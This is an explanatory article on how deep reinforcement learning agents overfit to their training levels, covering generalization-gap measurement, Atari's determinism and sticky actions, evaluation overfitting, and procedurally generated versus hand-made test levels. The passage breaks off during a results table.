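# Overfitting of deep reinforcement learning agents to their training environments

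## What it means for a reinforcement learning agent to overfit

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the part that learns is a neural network. An agent overfits when it does well in the situations it practised on but much worse in new ones of the same kind. For example, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) observed in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that agents which had mastered ten levels of a video game often failed badly on the eleventh.

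### The basic terms

The agent is the learner, and the environment is whatever it acts on, such as a game, a maze or a simulated robot arm. At every time step the environment is in some state, which is a full description of the situation. The agent receives an observation, which may be the whole state or only part of it, such as the pixels on a screen. The agent then picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a numerical reward. An episode is one run from a starting state to an ending such as death, success or a time limit. The return is the total reward collected in one episode. Many algorithms discount later reward, multiplying reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, with γ slightly below 1, so that a quick success counts for more than a slow one.

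A policy is the rule that picks actions. A value function estimates the return the agent will collect from a given state if it keeps following its policy. DQN (deep Q-network) learns the value of each available action and picks the action with the highest value. Actor-critic methods learn a policy (the actor) and a value function (the critic) together, and make an action more likely when its result is better than the critic's estimate. PPO (proximal policy optimization), a popular actor-critic method, also limits how much the policy can change in one update. Both approaches train the agent to increase its return in the training environment, and neither objective includes a term for situations the agent hasn't met.

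### Levels and the family they come from

A level is one instance of an environment, such as a maze layout, a game stage, or a starting configuration. Cobbe and colleagues built a platform game, CoinRun, in which a character starts at the far left and a coin lies at the far right, with obstacles between them. The coin is the only reward. A program generates each level from a random seed, an integer that fully determines the level, and a new seed almost always gives a new level.

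The usual model of a single environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function R, a distribution over starting states, and a transition function T(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. An MDP alone does not distinguish training levels from new ones. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses the contextual MDP, which adds a set of contexts C and a probability distribution p(c) over them. The context c identifies the level and can be a seed, an ID number or a list of physical parameters.

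The full state is a pair (s, c), where s changes from step to step and the environment draws c at the start of each episode and keeps it fixed until the end. The probability of moving from (s, c) to (s′, c′) is therefore zero whenever c′ differs from c. The starting state, the dynamics, the reward and what the agent sees may all depend on c, but the set of actions is the same for every c. For a fixed c, the environment is an ordinary MDP, which corresponds to one level.

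An agent trains on one set of contexts and is tested on another. In Procgen, a suite of generated games from OpenAI, each game is a separate contextual MDP whose contexts are seeds. In the standard protocol described by Kirk and colleagues, an agent trains for 25 million steps on 200 fixed seeds and is then tested on levels from the full range of seeds. The test is zero-shot, meaning that the agent's parameters stay frozen. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) instead uses contexts that set physical properties, such as gravity and friction, while the reward function stays the same.

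### The generalization gap

The generalization gap is the mean return on training levels minus the mean return on held-out levels:

gap(π) = (1/N) Σᵢ G(π, xᵢ) − (1/M) Σⱼ G(π, yⱼ)

Here π is the trained policy, x₁ to x_N are the N training levels, and y₁ to y_M are the M held-out levels. G(π, x) is the return that the policy collects on level x, averaged over several episodes if the policy or the game involves chance. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ballas and Pineau, 2018) uses the gap in this form, with each level given by a seed and M fixed at 100. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (Lyle, 2022) defines it with discounted returns. Discounting changes the size of the gap because discounted returns also depend on how quickly the policy collects reward.

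A large positive gap indicates overfitting. A gap of zero is weaker evidence of good generalization than it looks. Kirk and colleagues point out that a policy that acts at random will probably have no gap either, because it does equally badly everywhere. The gap therefore means little without the held-out return.

### Why hundreds of millions of frames are not enough

Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun for 256 million time steps. An agent restricted to 100 levels solved 99.4 per cent of episodes on those levels and 66.6 per cent on new ones, a gap of almost 33 percentage points. Its 256 million time steps, though an enormous amount of data by the standards of most machine learning, all came from the same 100 levels.

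Dividing the 256 million training steps among 100 levels gives 2.56 million steps per level. An optimal run takes between 50 and 500 steps, so this is enough for at least 5,000 such runs of every level. The agent gets plenty of information about those 100 levels but very little about the generator that made them. A face recognition data set with two million photographs of each of 100 faces would have the same defect. When the same researchers used a new level for every episode, an agent saw about two million levels in the same number of steps.

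*Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues, 2020) formalizes this. It treats a training level as a fixed function from action sequences to observations and rewards, so the same moves on the same level always give the same result. A single level can produce a vast number of different trajectories. CoinRun, for example, has seven actions, which allows more than 10⁴² possible sequences of 50 moves on one level. But the level is still one draw from the generator, and it plays the role of a single example in supervised learning.

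Training on a small set of levels in effect also changes the game the agent is playing. Across all of CoinRun, the ground beyond the edge of the screen may or may not hide a hazard, so a sensible player allows for both. With a fixed hundred levels, an agent that recognizes the level can know for certain whether a hazard is coming. Bertran and colleagues note that it can recognize a level by its appearance, such as the background theme, or by the sequence of events, as when only one training level has two enemies before the first platform. Blanking out the scenery would remove the first clue but not the second, which is harder to suppress because an agent that sees only part of the state also needs to remember past events for legitimate reasons.

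They also show that if values lie in a range of width C, the gap after training on n levels, averaged over the possible draws of those levels, is at most √(2C² · I / n). Here I is the mutual information between the set of training levels and the learned policy, which is roughly how much someone could work out about the training levels by inspecting the policy. The number of frames does not appear in the bound, and more practice on the same levels leaves n unchanged and may well raise I. Since I is hard to measure for a large network, the bound is more useful for explaining the direction of the effect than for predicting its size.

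### Three small mazes

A toy example shows why we cannot tell from training scores whether an agent has overfit. The agent starts at the bottom left of a three-by-three grid, and the goal is at the top right. The maze generator carves a single corridor of four moves between them, each going right (R) or up (U), and walls off the remaining cells. There are six such mazes: RRUU, UURR, RUUR, URRU, URUR and RURU. Bumping into a wall uses up a step and leaves the agent where it was. An episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, which earns a reward of 1, or after six steps. The first three mazes are for training and the other three are held out.

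The replayer has an open-loop policy, which means it plays a fixed sequence of actions without looking at the maze. Its sequence, RRUURR, solves all three training mazes. In the maze RRUU, it reaches the goal on the fourth step. In UURR, the first two moves hit a wall and the remaining four follow the corridor. In RUUR, only the second move hits a wall.

The recognizer matches a picture of the maze to one of three it has stored and plays the four-move route for that maze. The searcher stores nothing about particular mazes. It tries to move right, moves up if right is blocked, and repeats, which takes exactly six steps in any of the six mazes.

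| Agent | Steps in the training mazes | Mean return, training | Mean return, held out | Gap | Training return with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replayer | 4, 6, 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.66 |
| Recognizer | 4, 4, 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Searcher | 6, 6, 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.59 |

All three have a perfect training score. On the held-out mazes the replayer always gets stuck short of the goal, and so does the recognizer, because no four-move route solves more than one maze. The last column is the more worrying one. With a discount of 0.9 per step, the training objective ranks the only agent that generalizes last, since searching costs time and recall does not. (A fourth agent, one that read the corridor off the picture and followed it, would take four steps in all six mazes. Its training record would be identical to the recognizer's.)

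Trained networks show the same pattern. Bertran and colleagues trained a baseline agent on 500 levels of CoinRun, where reaching the coin earns a reward of 10. It averaged 9.74 on those levels and 7.47 on new ones. An agent trained on unlimited levels averaged 9.14 on the same 500 levels and 9.05 on new ones. On those of the 500 levels that it solved, it took an average of 4.65 more steps than the baseline, in episodes of about 45 to 50 steps. The difference varied widely between levels, but the baseline's faster average is consistent with their description of it as a speed-runner, a player who races through a memorized course.

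Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, attribute the problem to what the agent cannot know. In their example, a robot zookeeper has to find the otters. It can peek through the enclosure windows, which works 95 per cent of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map. Training favours the map, because the robot can learn to read every training zoo's map perfectly. But if its map-reading works in fewer than 95 per cent of new zoos, peeking is the better policy for them.

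In one test of this idea, an agent saw a picture of a piece of clothing and guessed its label until it was right, losing a point for each wrong guess. DQN learned to give one fixed answer per picture, so when its first guess on a new picture was wrong, it kept repeating that guess. Two variants matched DQN in training and did better on new pictures. One guessed at random after a mistake, and the other worked down its list of likely labels.

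### Three failures under one name

Researchers use "fails to generalize" to describe at least three different situations, and a result about one may not hold for the others.

The gap formula measures how much an agent's return drops on new levels from the same generator. Training and held-out levels differ only by random sampling, so a systematic drop means that the agent learned something specific to its training levels. This in-distribution case is the closest match to overfitting in supervised learning.

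An agent may also fail because the game has changed, for example through heavier gravity, new colours, different enemies or a goal in another place. The test levels are then out-of-distribution, meaning that they differ in a way that never appeared in training. The maze searcher has no gap across the six corridors, but it never presses left, so it would fail as soon as the generator produced a corridor that turns left. That failure would not be evidence of memorization. Moving a robot policy from simulation to the physical world is a practical example of such a change. Kirk and colleagues doubt that any method can improve generalization in this broad sense without further assumptions, and suggest that gains under some changes may reduce performance under others. A report that an agent failed after a change should therefore include whether anything in training could have taught it to cope.

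An agent can also fail inside a familiar level when it is in an unusual state. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* using Amidar, a Pac-Man-like game in which the player earns reward by covering the line segments of a board while avoiding five enemies. They trained DQN agents from the game's single fixed starting position, then filled in one segment before play began, leaving the board slightly closer to completion. The agent's reward fell by an order of magnitude. When they filled in segments or moved the player's starting position, the agents mostly stood still and often covered no segments before the episode ended.

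Witty and colleagues classify states by which policies could reach them from a given start. On-policy states are those the agent encounters when following its own policy. Off-policy states are those some other policy would reach from the same start. Unreachable states are valid positions that no policy could reach from that start, such as the Amidar board with a segment already filled. Testing an agent in its training game from the usual start covers only on-policy states.

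Whether an unusual state counts as a new level depends on the generator. Bertran and colleagues count every distinct starting condition as a separate training instance, so if a generator varies the starting position, an unusual start is just another held-out level. Amidar had no such variation, so it had no held-out levels on which to measure a generalization gap. Playing well in every reachable state is also not enough to show generalization. Witty and colleagues point out that in a small grid world, an agent with only a lookup table could visit every reachable state during training and learn the right value for each. Its failure to generalize would appear only in states it could not have visited.

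## Why benchmarks that train and test on the same game hid the problem

Games for the Atari 2600 console became the main testing ground for deep reinforcement learning. Researchers usually trained an agent on one game from a fixed starting position and reported its score on the same game from the same position. That left no held-out levels, so an agent that had memorized the game could score as well as one that had learned to play it.

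### The Arcade Learning Environment

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2013) introduced the software behind this practice. The software, known as ALE, uses Stella, an emulator of the Atari 2600 console, to turn each game into a reinforcement learning problem. The agent receives the screen, 160 by 210 pixels, and picks one of 18 joystick actions. Its reward is usually the change in the game's score since the last step, and an episode runs from a reset until the game is over. Every game has the same interface, so a researcher can run one algorithm on dozens of games without rewriting it.

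Bellemare and colleagues wanted to measure general ability, using test problems that were varied, interesting to people, and made by an independent party so that no researcher could slant them towards a favourite method. They also knew the rule against testing on the training data, and they applied it by separating the games used for tuning from the games used for testing. They chose settings such as the learning rate on five games (Asterix, Beam Rider, Freeway, Seaquest and Space Invaders), then ran the finished methods on 50 others, picked at random. On each of those 50 games, a new agent trained for 5,000 episodes and then played 500 more of the same game with learning switched off.

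This split can reveal when a method suits only the games its designers worked with. DISCO, one of the five methods in the paper, was designed to detect objects on the screen. It did reasonably well on the five tuning games but much worse on the rest. But the split doesn't show whether an agent that has learned Boxing can play a version of Boxing it hasn't practised.

Later researchers did not always keep even the split between games. By 2017, when Machado, Bellemare and colleagues reviewed the field's methods in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, hundreds of papers had used the ALE. Some researchers had chosen their settings using the whole suite of games, and others had tuned them separately for each game. Many followed the 2015 DQN paper in reporting the best policy found at any point in training, which biases the score upwards unless someone evaluates that policy again independently.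 A standard run had grown to 200 million frames per game, or about 38 days of play. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar scale, with dozens of tasks and the equivalent of 30 days of experience on each. As with CoinRun, all that experience of a game came from very few starting points, usually just one on the ALE.

### A game that never varies

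The Atari 2600 had no source of randomness, so the emulator is deterministic in almost all games. It always starts in the same state, and the same actions always lead to the same outcome. A sequence of joystick moves that earns a high score once will earn that score every time. An agent can therefore do well by finding one such sequence and replaying it, which is called an open-loop policy.

Some of the ALE's developers wrote an algorithm, the Brute, to exploit this. It builds a tree in which each node is the full record of actions and screens since the start of the episode, and each branch is an action tried from there. It stores the reward earned on every branch and works backwards from the ends of the tree to find the best return reachable from each node. Then it plays the best sequence found so far, with an occasional random action to look for a better one. In a deterministic game, trying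 an action once at a node is enough to learn exactly what it does there. The actions also determine the screens, so recording the screens adds no information.

Machado and colleagues report that in an earlier comparison the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. Their own comparison, which used a different protocol and 50 million frames of play on each of five games, had more mixed results. The Brute scored 6,909 on Asterix against 3,501 for DQN, and 1,432 on Space Invaders against 673. It lost on the other three games, including Freeway, where it scored 1.1 against DQN's 32.2. So replay was not always the best strategy, and these results do not show that DQN was replaying anything. But nobody could tell from a score on the deterministic ALE whether an agent was reacting to the game.

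### Adding chance to the game

Researchers tried several ways of making blind replay fail. The mildest is the no-op start, in which the agent must do nothing for a random number of steps, from 0 to k, before it takes control. This does not alter the agent's actions, but everything after the start is still deterministic. If k is 30, there are at most 31 starting states, and a method like the Brute can store a good action sequence for each. Machado and colleagues give Freeway as an example of a game in which the delay makes no difference.

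Human starts place the agent at a point taken from a recording of a person playing. The situations are more varied, but the list of starting points is still finite and the game is deterministic from then on. The scores are also hard to compare, because an agent can win 21 points in a full game of Pong but not if it takes over late in the match.

Other remedies introduce chance throughout the episode. One has a small probability of replacing each of the agent's actions with a random one. This prevents exact replay, but it can also make an agent fail even when it chooses good actions. In Q*bert, for example, a single random move can send the player off the edge of the pyramid, and the player then loses a life. Another remedy, random frame skips, makes each action last for a random number of frames. The agent's choices always take effect, but it cannot react to anything new until the current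 action ends.

Machado and colleagues proposed sticky actions instead. At each time step the environment either carries out the action the agent has chosen or repeats the action it carried out last:

Aₜ = aₜ with probability 1 − ς, and Aₜ = Aₜ₋₁ with probability ς

Here aₜ is the action the agent chooses at time t, Aₜ is the action the game receives, and ς is the stickiness, which they set to 0.25. They wanted the randomness to depend only on the chosen action and the previous one, to leave the games about as hard as before for agents that do not rely on determinism, and to need no changes inside the emulator.

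The disturbance is small. If the agent keeps choosing the same new action, the chance that it takes effect exactly k steps late is 0.75 × 0.25ᵏ, and the average delay is a third of a step. The rule applies at every frame, so at the console's 60 frames a second this is about six milliseconds. The agent can also switch to another action before the new one takes effect. In Q*bert, it can switch to doing nothing before it lands on the edge of the pyramid, and the unwanted hop will probably not continue. A fixed random delay would not give it that chance.

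Small delays add up in blind replay, though. If each of 100 actions differs from the one before and has a 0.75 chance of taking effect on time, the whole sequence runs undisturbed with probability 0.75¹⁰⁰, or about 3.2 × 10⁻¹³. The agents in the original ALE experiments acted 12 times a second, so 100 actions took about eight seconds.

Machado and colleagues ran the comparison again with sticky actions on during both training and scoring:

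| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

With sticky actions, the Brute lost at least 60 per cent of its score on every game. It scored 308 on Asterix, close to the 288 that Bellemare and colleagues recorded, under somewhat different conditions, for an agent that picked actions at random. DQN never lost more than 11 per cent. An older learning method that used hand-designed features lost up to 19 per cent, so sticky actions make the games a little harder even for agents that don't rely on memorized moves.

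### What sticky actions leave untested

The calculation above depends on the actions changing. A sticky action makes no difference if the agent was going to repeat its last action anyway, so a sequence of 100 actions with only ten changes has about a 6 per cent chance of running undisturbed, and a sequence with no changes can't be disturbed at all. Bellemare and colleagues tested an agent that held a single action for the whole episode. With the best choice of action, it scored 650 on Asterix, compared with an average of 620 for a human beginner. Sticky actions therefore rule out long, finely timed replay, but they don't rule out every policy that ignores the screen.

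Sticky actions also do not create any new levels. An agent can look at the screen and correct for a late move, yet have learned only the levels it trained on. Suppose that in the three-by-three mazes described earlier, sticky actions with ς = 0.25 apply from the second move onwards. The mean training return of the replayer, which plays RRUURR without looking, drops from 1 to about 0.70. Suppose also that the recognizer now checks its position before every move of its stored route. A repeated move then only bumps it into a wall and wastes a step. Its return on the training mazes is still about 0.97, which makes it look robust, but its return on the three held-out mazes is still 0.

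*A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) found that sticky actions also failed to expose networks that had memorized mazes.

### When the designers overfit

An algorithm's designers can also fit it too closely to a benchmark. Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues (2011) analysed this problem two years before the ALE paper, in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*. Evaluation overfitting occurs when an algorithm scores well in the evaluation but does not perform well across its target distribution, the range of conditions it is meant for.

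Whiteson and colleagues were most concerned about environment overfitting, in which the learning algorithm itself is too specialized to the environment used to score it. A designer with a simulator can try many learning rates, initial values and ways of representing the state, and keep whatever works best there. In the extreme case, a designer could write the optimal policy for the Mountain Car benchmark into the "algorithm", which would then outscore every competitor that had to learn. They think the bias is usually unintentional, but they want evaluations that would work even if it were deliberate.

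Environment overfitting, in which designers tune an algorithm to a benchmark, needs a different test from an agent's overfitting to its levels. An evaluator tests for the first by having the algorithm learn from scratch in environments it was not tuned on, and for the second by freezing the trained policy and running it on new levels. DISCO failed the first kind of test, even though every DISCO agent was trained and scored on the same game. Conversely, researchers could develop an algorithm without ever looking at CoinRun, train it on 100 CoinRun levels, and get an agent that has memorized them.

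Fresh data from a simulator protects against overfitting only if it includes new versions of whatever the agent might have memorized. Whiteson and colleagues thought that overfitting by the agent was typically not a concern in reinforcement learning because an evaluator can generate unlimited fresh data from a simulator, but that data may not vary in the necessary way. In a deterministic Atari game, repeating the same actions produces the same episode. In CoinRun restricted to 100 levels, every new episode takes place on one of those 100.

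They proposed scoring algorithms on many environments drawn from a distribution. In their main experiment, they randomly varied the noise, starting conditions and observation scale of three classic problems. For each kind of algorithm, they used 25 sampled environments to choose the best of 3,024 configurations, which then learned from scratch in each of 100 new environments. One algorithm, which adjusted to the range of values it observed, did about as well as a version given the correct range in advance, and better than a version with one fixed range wide enough for every environment. On a single environment, this ability would have looked useless, because a designer could measure the range beforehand and set it by hand.

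### The case for testing on the training game

Training and testing on the same Atari game was reasonable given the benchmark's purpose. Bellemare and colleagues wanted to know whether one learning algorithm could master many different games without help specific to any of them, so each game tested the algorithm rather than the trained agent. An algorithm that learns 50 unfamiliar games has shown some generality, even if none of the 50 agents could cope with a changed version of its own game.

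The definition of reinforcement learning supports this view. Zhang and colleagues note that researchers usually define it as continual learning, with no separate training and test stages. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible in the environment it is in. For the ALE, Machado and colleagues recommend skipping a separate evaluation phase and reporting the average score over the last episodes of training (the last 100 in their own results), because an agent that learns continually should play well while it learns.

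Some real tasks also hardly change. If a robot arm makes the same movement in the same factory cell every day, its failure in a different cell may not matter. Whiteson and colleagues accept that a score can be important in itself when the evaluation matches the real problem exactly. They call it fitting, not overfitting, when a designer tailors an algorithm to the conditions it will face. Zhang and colleagues compare memorized behaviour to muscle memory, which lets people act quickly without thinking through every detail but is also brittle. They mention a bicycle altered so that the handlebars steer the wrong way, which can take a practised rider months to relearn.

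This last argument applies only if the task stays fixed in every respect the agent relies on, and the factory owner may not know which respects those are. Whiteson and colleagues also point out that if the target is a single, fully known environment, learning is unnecessary because a planning method could compute the policy directly.

### The case against

Even if the defence is right about algorithms, a score on the training game is still very weak evidence of how the trained agent would do on new levels. Cobbe and colleagues make this complaint about the most common benchmarks, and argue that the lack of separate training and test sets also affected which methods researchers used. Regularization techniques discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely, for example by penalizing large weights. They are routine in supervised learning, but deep reinforcement learning researchers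 used them much less often. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that this was because regularization has no visible benefit when the training and test sets are the same.

A technique that gives up a little training return for much better play on new levels would rank lower on a benchmark that trains and tests on the same game, just as the searcher came last on discounted training return in the toy mazes. The range-adjusting algorithm of Whiteson and colleagues is a similar case, since its advantage appears only when the environment varies.

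Vinitsky (2026) challenges the other half of the defence, that a suite of games measures the quality of an algorithm. In *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms*, a blog post from August 2026, he argues that every paper on a new algorithm is a claim about generalization, whether or not it says so. He writes that readers care about Atari scores only because they hope an improvement will carry over to some other, unspecified problem. He calls this the hidden challenge problem. In computer vision, standard data sets such as ImageNet were interesting in themselves and broadly similar to other problems people wanted to solve, so progress on them was meaningful. Reinforcement learning has no agreed problem of that kind for checking whether a gain on Atari transfers.

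In Vinitsky's account, readers therefore take the main idea from a paper and ignore its results. He thinks this is why variants of PPO are still widely used a decade after its invention. PPO has already worked in games, robotics and language models, which is much stronger evidence than a table of benchmark scores. The post has no data on how readers behave, and PPO may have remained popular for other reasons, such as newer algorithms not being much better. But even if he is wrong about PPO, a higher average score across 50 games is hard to interpret if researchers do not know how their benchmarks relate to the problems they care about.

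Vinitsky asks whether an algorithm's advantage on one problem carries over to another. Testing on held-out levels would not settle that, because an algorithm could do equally well on CoinRun's training and held-out levels and still be a poor choice for controlling a robot. He suggests testing algorithms on a very large number of environments, with an agreed rule for ranking the results, and using fast simulators such as PufferLib to keep the computation manageable. He admits that these environments may still not resemble the hidden problem, and that even 50 repeated training runs can be too few for a statistically significant comparison.

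### What papers do now

Most papers that propose a general-purpose algorithm still seem to score agents in the environments they trained in. *OCAtari* (2023) describes Atari games as the most common environments for testing reinforcement learning algorithms, and Vinitsky's post treats Atari and a standard suite of simulated control tasks as the usual benchmarks in 2026. In the undated slides *Is My RL Algorithm a Good Tool?*, Eimer describes current practice as choosing algorithms and environments, fixing the settings, running everything several times to allow for chance, and comparing the average reward. These steps don't include setting aside levels or environments for a test.

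Papers about generalization, such as the Procgen protocol and the 2025 work on Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination, do test agents beyond the levels or conditions they trained on. Neither Vinitsky nor Eimer counted papers, so it is unclear how many from 2025 and 2026 hold out levels. Unless a new algorithm paper describes a train-test split, readers should assume that its scores come from the training environment.

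An Atari score may have been obtained without sticky actions. Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018) compared settings in *Dopamine*, which introduced a software package for this kind of research. The published versions of DQN and three of its best-known successors (C51, Rainbow and IQN) did not use sticky actions, while Dopamine uses them by default. The choice of settings can change which algorithm appears to be best. On Seaquest, C51 was well ahead of the others with the published settings, but IQN led with Dopamine's. Several other settings also differed, including whether losing a life ends an episode, so sticky actions may not have caused the change in ranking. However, Castro and colleagues attribute most of the change in the size of the scores to sticky actions, so Atari scores obtained with and without them should not be compared.

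## Choosing the training levels and the test levels

To measure a generalization gap, an evaluator trains an agent on some levels and tests it on others held back from training. Usually, either people design the levels by hand or a program generates them. The source of the levels matters as much as the split, because it determines which failures a test can detect.

Hand-made levels are scarce. The original Super Mario Bros has only 32 (Risi and Togelius, 2019, *Increasing Generality in Machine Learning through Procedural Content Generation*). But a designer can give each level something new. In the Sonic the Hedgehog games, for example, one area has levers that throw the player into the air, and another has a swing that the player must leave at the right moment. A generator, like those in CoinRun and Procgen, can make as many levels as needed, but it builds them all by the same rules.

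Kirk and colleagues note that if the generator accepts only a random seed, the only meaningful choice is how many seeds to train on. An agent that trains on a few seeds can memorize those levels, and testing it on new seeds will reveal this. An agent that trains on all but a few seeds rarely sees the same level twice, so the gap between its training and test scores should be close to zero, even if it could not play a hand-designed level.

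### Training on one source and testing on both

In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) compared the two sources directly. They used the General Video Game AI framework (GVG-AI), a collection of more than 160 simple two-dimensional games, and picked four that come with five hand-made levels each. In Zelda, the player finds a key and takes it to a door while avoiding or killing enemies. In Frogs, the player crosses roads and rivers. In Solarfox, the player collects gems under enemy fire, and in Boulderdash, the player collects them among falling boulders.

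Each game has its own level generator, based on a study of the hand-made levels. The Zelda generator builds a maze, removes some of its walls at random and puts the player on a random empty tile. It then places the key, the door and the enemies far from the player. A difficulty setting between 0 and 1 controls how complicated the layout is and how many objects the level contains. Each generator can make roughly 10⁸ different levels at low difficulty and 10²⁴ at high difficulty.

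The agents learned from the screen with A2C, an actor-critic method. Some trained on a single hand-made level, some on four, and others on a new generated level in every episode. The generated levels either had a fixed difficulty or followed a scheme called Progressive PCG, which starts at difficulty 0, adds 0.01 after each win and subtracts 0.01 after each loss. The difficulty therefore stops rising once the agent wins only about half its episodes. Justesen and colleagues generally repeated each kind of training four times and ran each trained agent for 30 episodes on every test set.

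These are the mean Zelda scores after 60 million training steps, with scores on training levels in bold. The generated test levels are at full difficulty.

| Trained on | New generated levels | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | 0.51 | **6.97** | −0.45 | −0.53 | 0.07 | −0.58 |
| Levels 0 to 3 | 2.37 | **6.95** | **7.17** | **7.20** | **8.17** | 1.91 |
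| Generated, full difficulty | 3.56 | 2.40 | 1.37 | 1.49 | 2.88 | −0.62 |
| Generated, progressive | 4.28 | 2.67 | 3.35 | 2.43 | 1.89 | 0.96 |
| (Random play) | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.17 | −0.11 | −0.07 | 0.18 |
| (Maximum possible) | 6.87 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 8 |

The agents trained on level 0 scored close to the maximum there but did worse than random play on three of the other four hand-made levels. Training on four levels helped, but the score on level 4 was still only 1.91.

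Agents trained on generated levels at full difficulty had little opportunity to memorize any of them, and they scored 3.56 on new ones. On hand-made level 4 they scored −0.62, below random play. Another 40 million training steps raised their score on new generated levels to 4.38, but they still scored −0.29 on level 4. Agents that had seen only four hand-made levels did better on level 4 than any of the agents trained on generated levels, but worse on new generated levels. Level 4 is a single level, so the size of that advantage is uncertain.

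### Overfitting to the generator

Justesen and colleagues describe this as overfitting on a higher level, to the distribution of generated levels. We can separate it from memorization of particular levels by splitting the total drop in return into two parts:

R_train − R_hand = (R_train − R_new) + (R_new − R_hand)

R_train is the mean return on the generated training levels, R_new is the mean return on held-out levels from the same generator, and R_hand is the mean return on hand-made levels. The generalization gap is R_train − R_new. Training on levels from more seeds tends to shrink this gap, but it doesn't directly reduce the difference R_new − R_hand, because all the generator's levels follow the same design rules.

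In *Rotation, Translation, and Cropping for Zero-Shot Generalization*, Ye, Khalifa and colleagues (2020) trained agents on a simplified version of Zelda without walls or enemies. In all 1,190 training levels, the key and the door were to the left of the starting point. The agents won every training level but none of the 1,190 test levels with the key and door on the right. Ye and colleagues examined the agents' play in early experiments and found that the agents had simply learned to go left. Testing on held-out levels with the key and door on the left would not have revealed this problem.

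The second bracket is hard to interpret because hand-made levels may be harder or offer more points. Dividing each score by the maximum possible score corrects for the difference in points. In Zelda, agents trained at full difficulty earned 52 per cent of the maximum on new generated levels and 18 per cent on the hand-made ones. In Boulderdash they earned 28 and 14 per cent, and in Solarfox 63 and 62 per cent, though the Solarfox result comes from a single training run. Difficulty is harder to rule out. The agents trained on Zelda levels 0 to 3 earned 82 to 90 per cent of the maximum on those levels, so A2C can earn most of the points there, but the agents may have done so by memorizing the levels.

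In Frogs, agents trained at full difficulty learned nothing. Agents trained with Progressive PCG won 57 per cent of episodes on hard generated levels but never won on the five hand-made levels. One of those five starts the player in a row with a river, which never happens in the generated levels. Justesen and colleagues could not fully explain the failures on the other four.

They also tried to measure how closely the generated levels resembled the hand-made ones. For each game, they generated 1,000 levels, used principal component analysis to reduce each layout to two numbers, and looked for clusters. The hand-made Boulderdash levels were all far from the generated ones. The hand-made Zelda levels were in the same cluster as the generated levels, but agents still did much worse on them. Two numbers leave out most of a layout, so a level that looks typical by this measure may still require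 something the agent has not learned. The method can reveal a mismatch between generated and hand-made levels, but researchers still have to run the agent on the hand-made levels to find out how well it plays them.

Many studies still take their training and test levels from the same generator. In *Stack more levels*, Arimura, Li and Togelius (2026) trained PPO agents on up to 50,000 generated Mario levels and tested them on 1,000 others from the same generator. Their best agent completed 85.5 per cent of the test levels within ten attempts. This is good evidence of how the agent would do on new levels from that generator, but it doesn't show how it would do on Nintendo's original 32 levels.

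Selecting the training levels more carefully may help. *PACE* (Yuan, Yin et al., 2026) scored each randomly generated level by how much one training update on it would change the policy's parameters, and trained more often on high-scoring levels. On out-of-distribution levels of MiniGrid, a family of grid worlds, the average over the middle half of the results was 0.964, compared with 0.808 for the best earlier method. But a method like this can select only from the levels its generator produces.

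If there are no hand-made levels, an evaluator can withhold some of the generator's possible output from training. *Obstacle Tower* (2019) describes two such tests for a game with generated towers. In the weaker one, agents train on 100 seeds and play five new ones. The stronger one also changes the visual theme to one that the agents have never seen. Unity's *Announcing Obstacle Tower Challenge winners and open source release* says that a contest based on the game used only the weaker test because the organizers' baseline agents "performed catastrophically" on the stronger one. That was understandable for a contest, but it meant that the contest didn't test whether agents depended on the familiar themes. *Kinetix* (2024), a benchmark of simulated physics tasks, supplies a random generator and 74 hand-designed levels, so its users can test agents on both generated and hand-designed levels.

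### Training on one or two hand-made levels

Using only hand-made levels avoids the generator's regularities, but it leaves very few levels for either set. Balla, Lucas and Perez-Liebana (2020), in *Evaluating Generalisation in General Video Game Playing*, studied an extreme case. A GVG-AI competition gives entrants two levels of each game for training and hides three, and they report that even the best entries did no better than random play on the hidden levels. They trained three versions of A2C for 50 million frames on one or two of a game's five levels, then ran zero-shot tests on all five. The table gives win rates for the basic version when it trained on two levels:

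| Game | Training levels | Wins on training levels | Wins on the other three, in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aliens | 0 and 1 | 97%, 97% | 22%, 0%, 3% |
| Missile Command | 0 and 1 | 100%, 100% | 0%, 2%, 100% |
| Zelda | 0 and 4 | 72%, 77% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Seaquest | 0 and 1 | 88%, 82% | 70%, 15%, 10% |
| Seaquest | 0 and 3 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100%, 100% |

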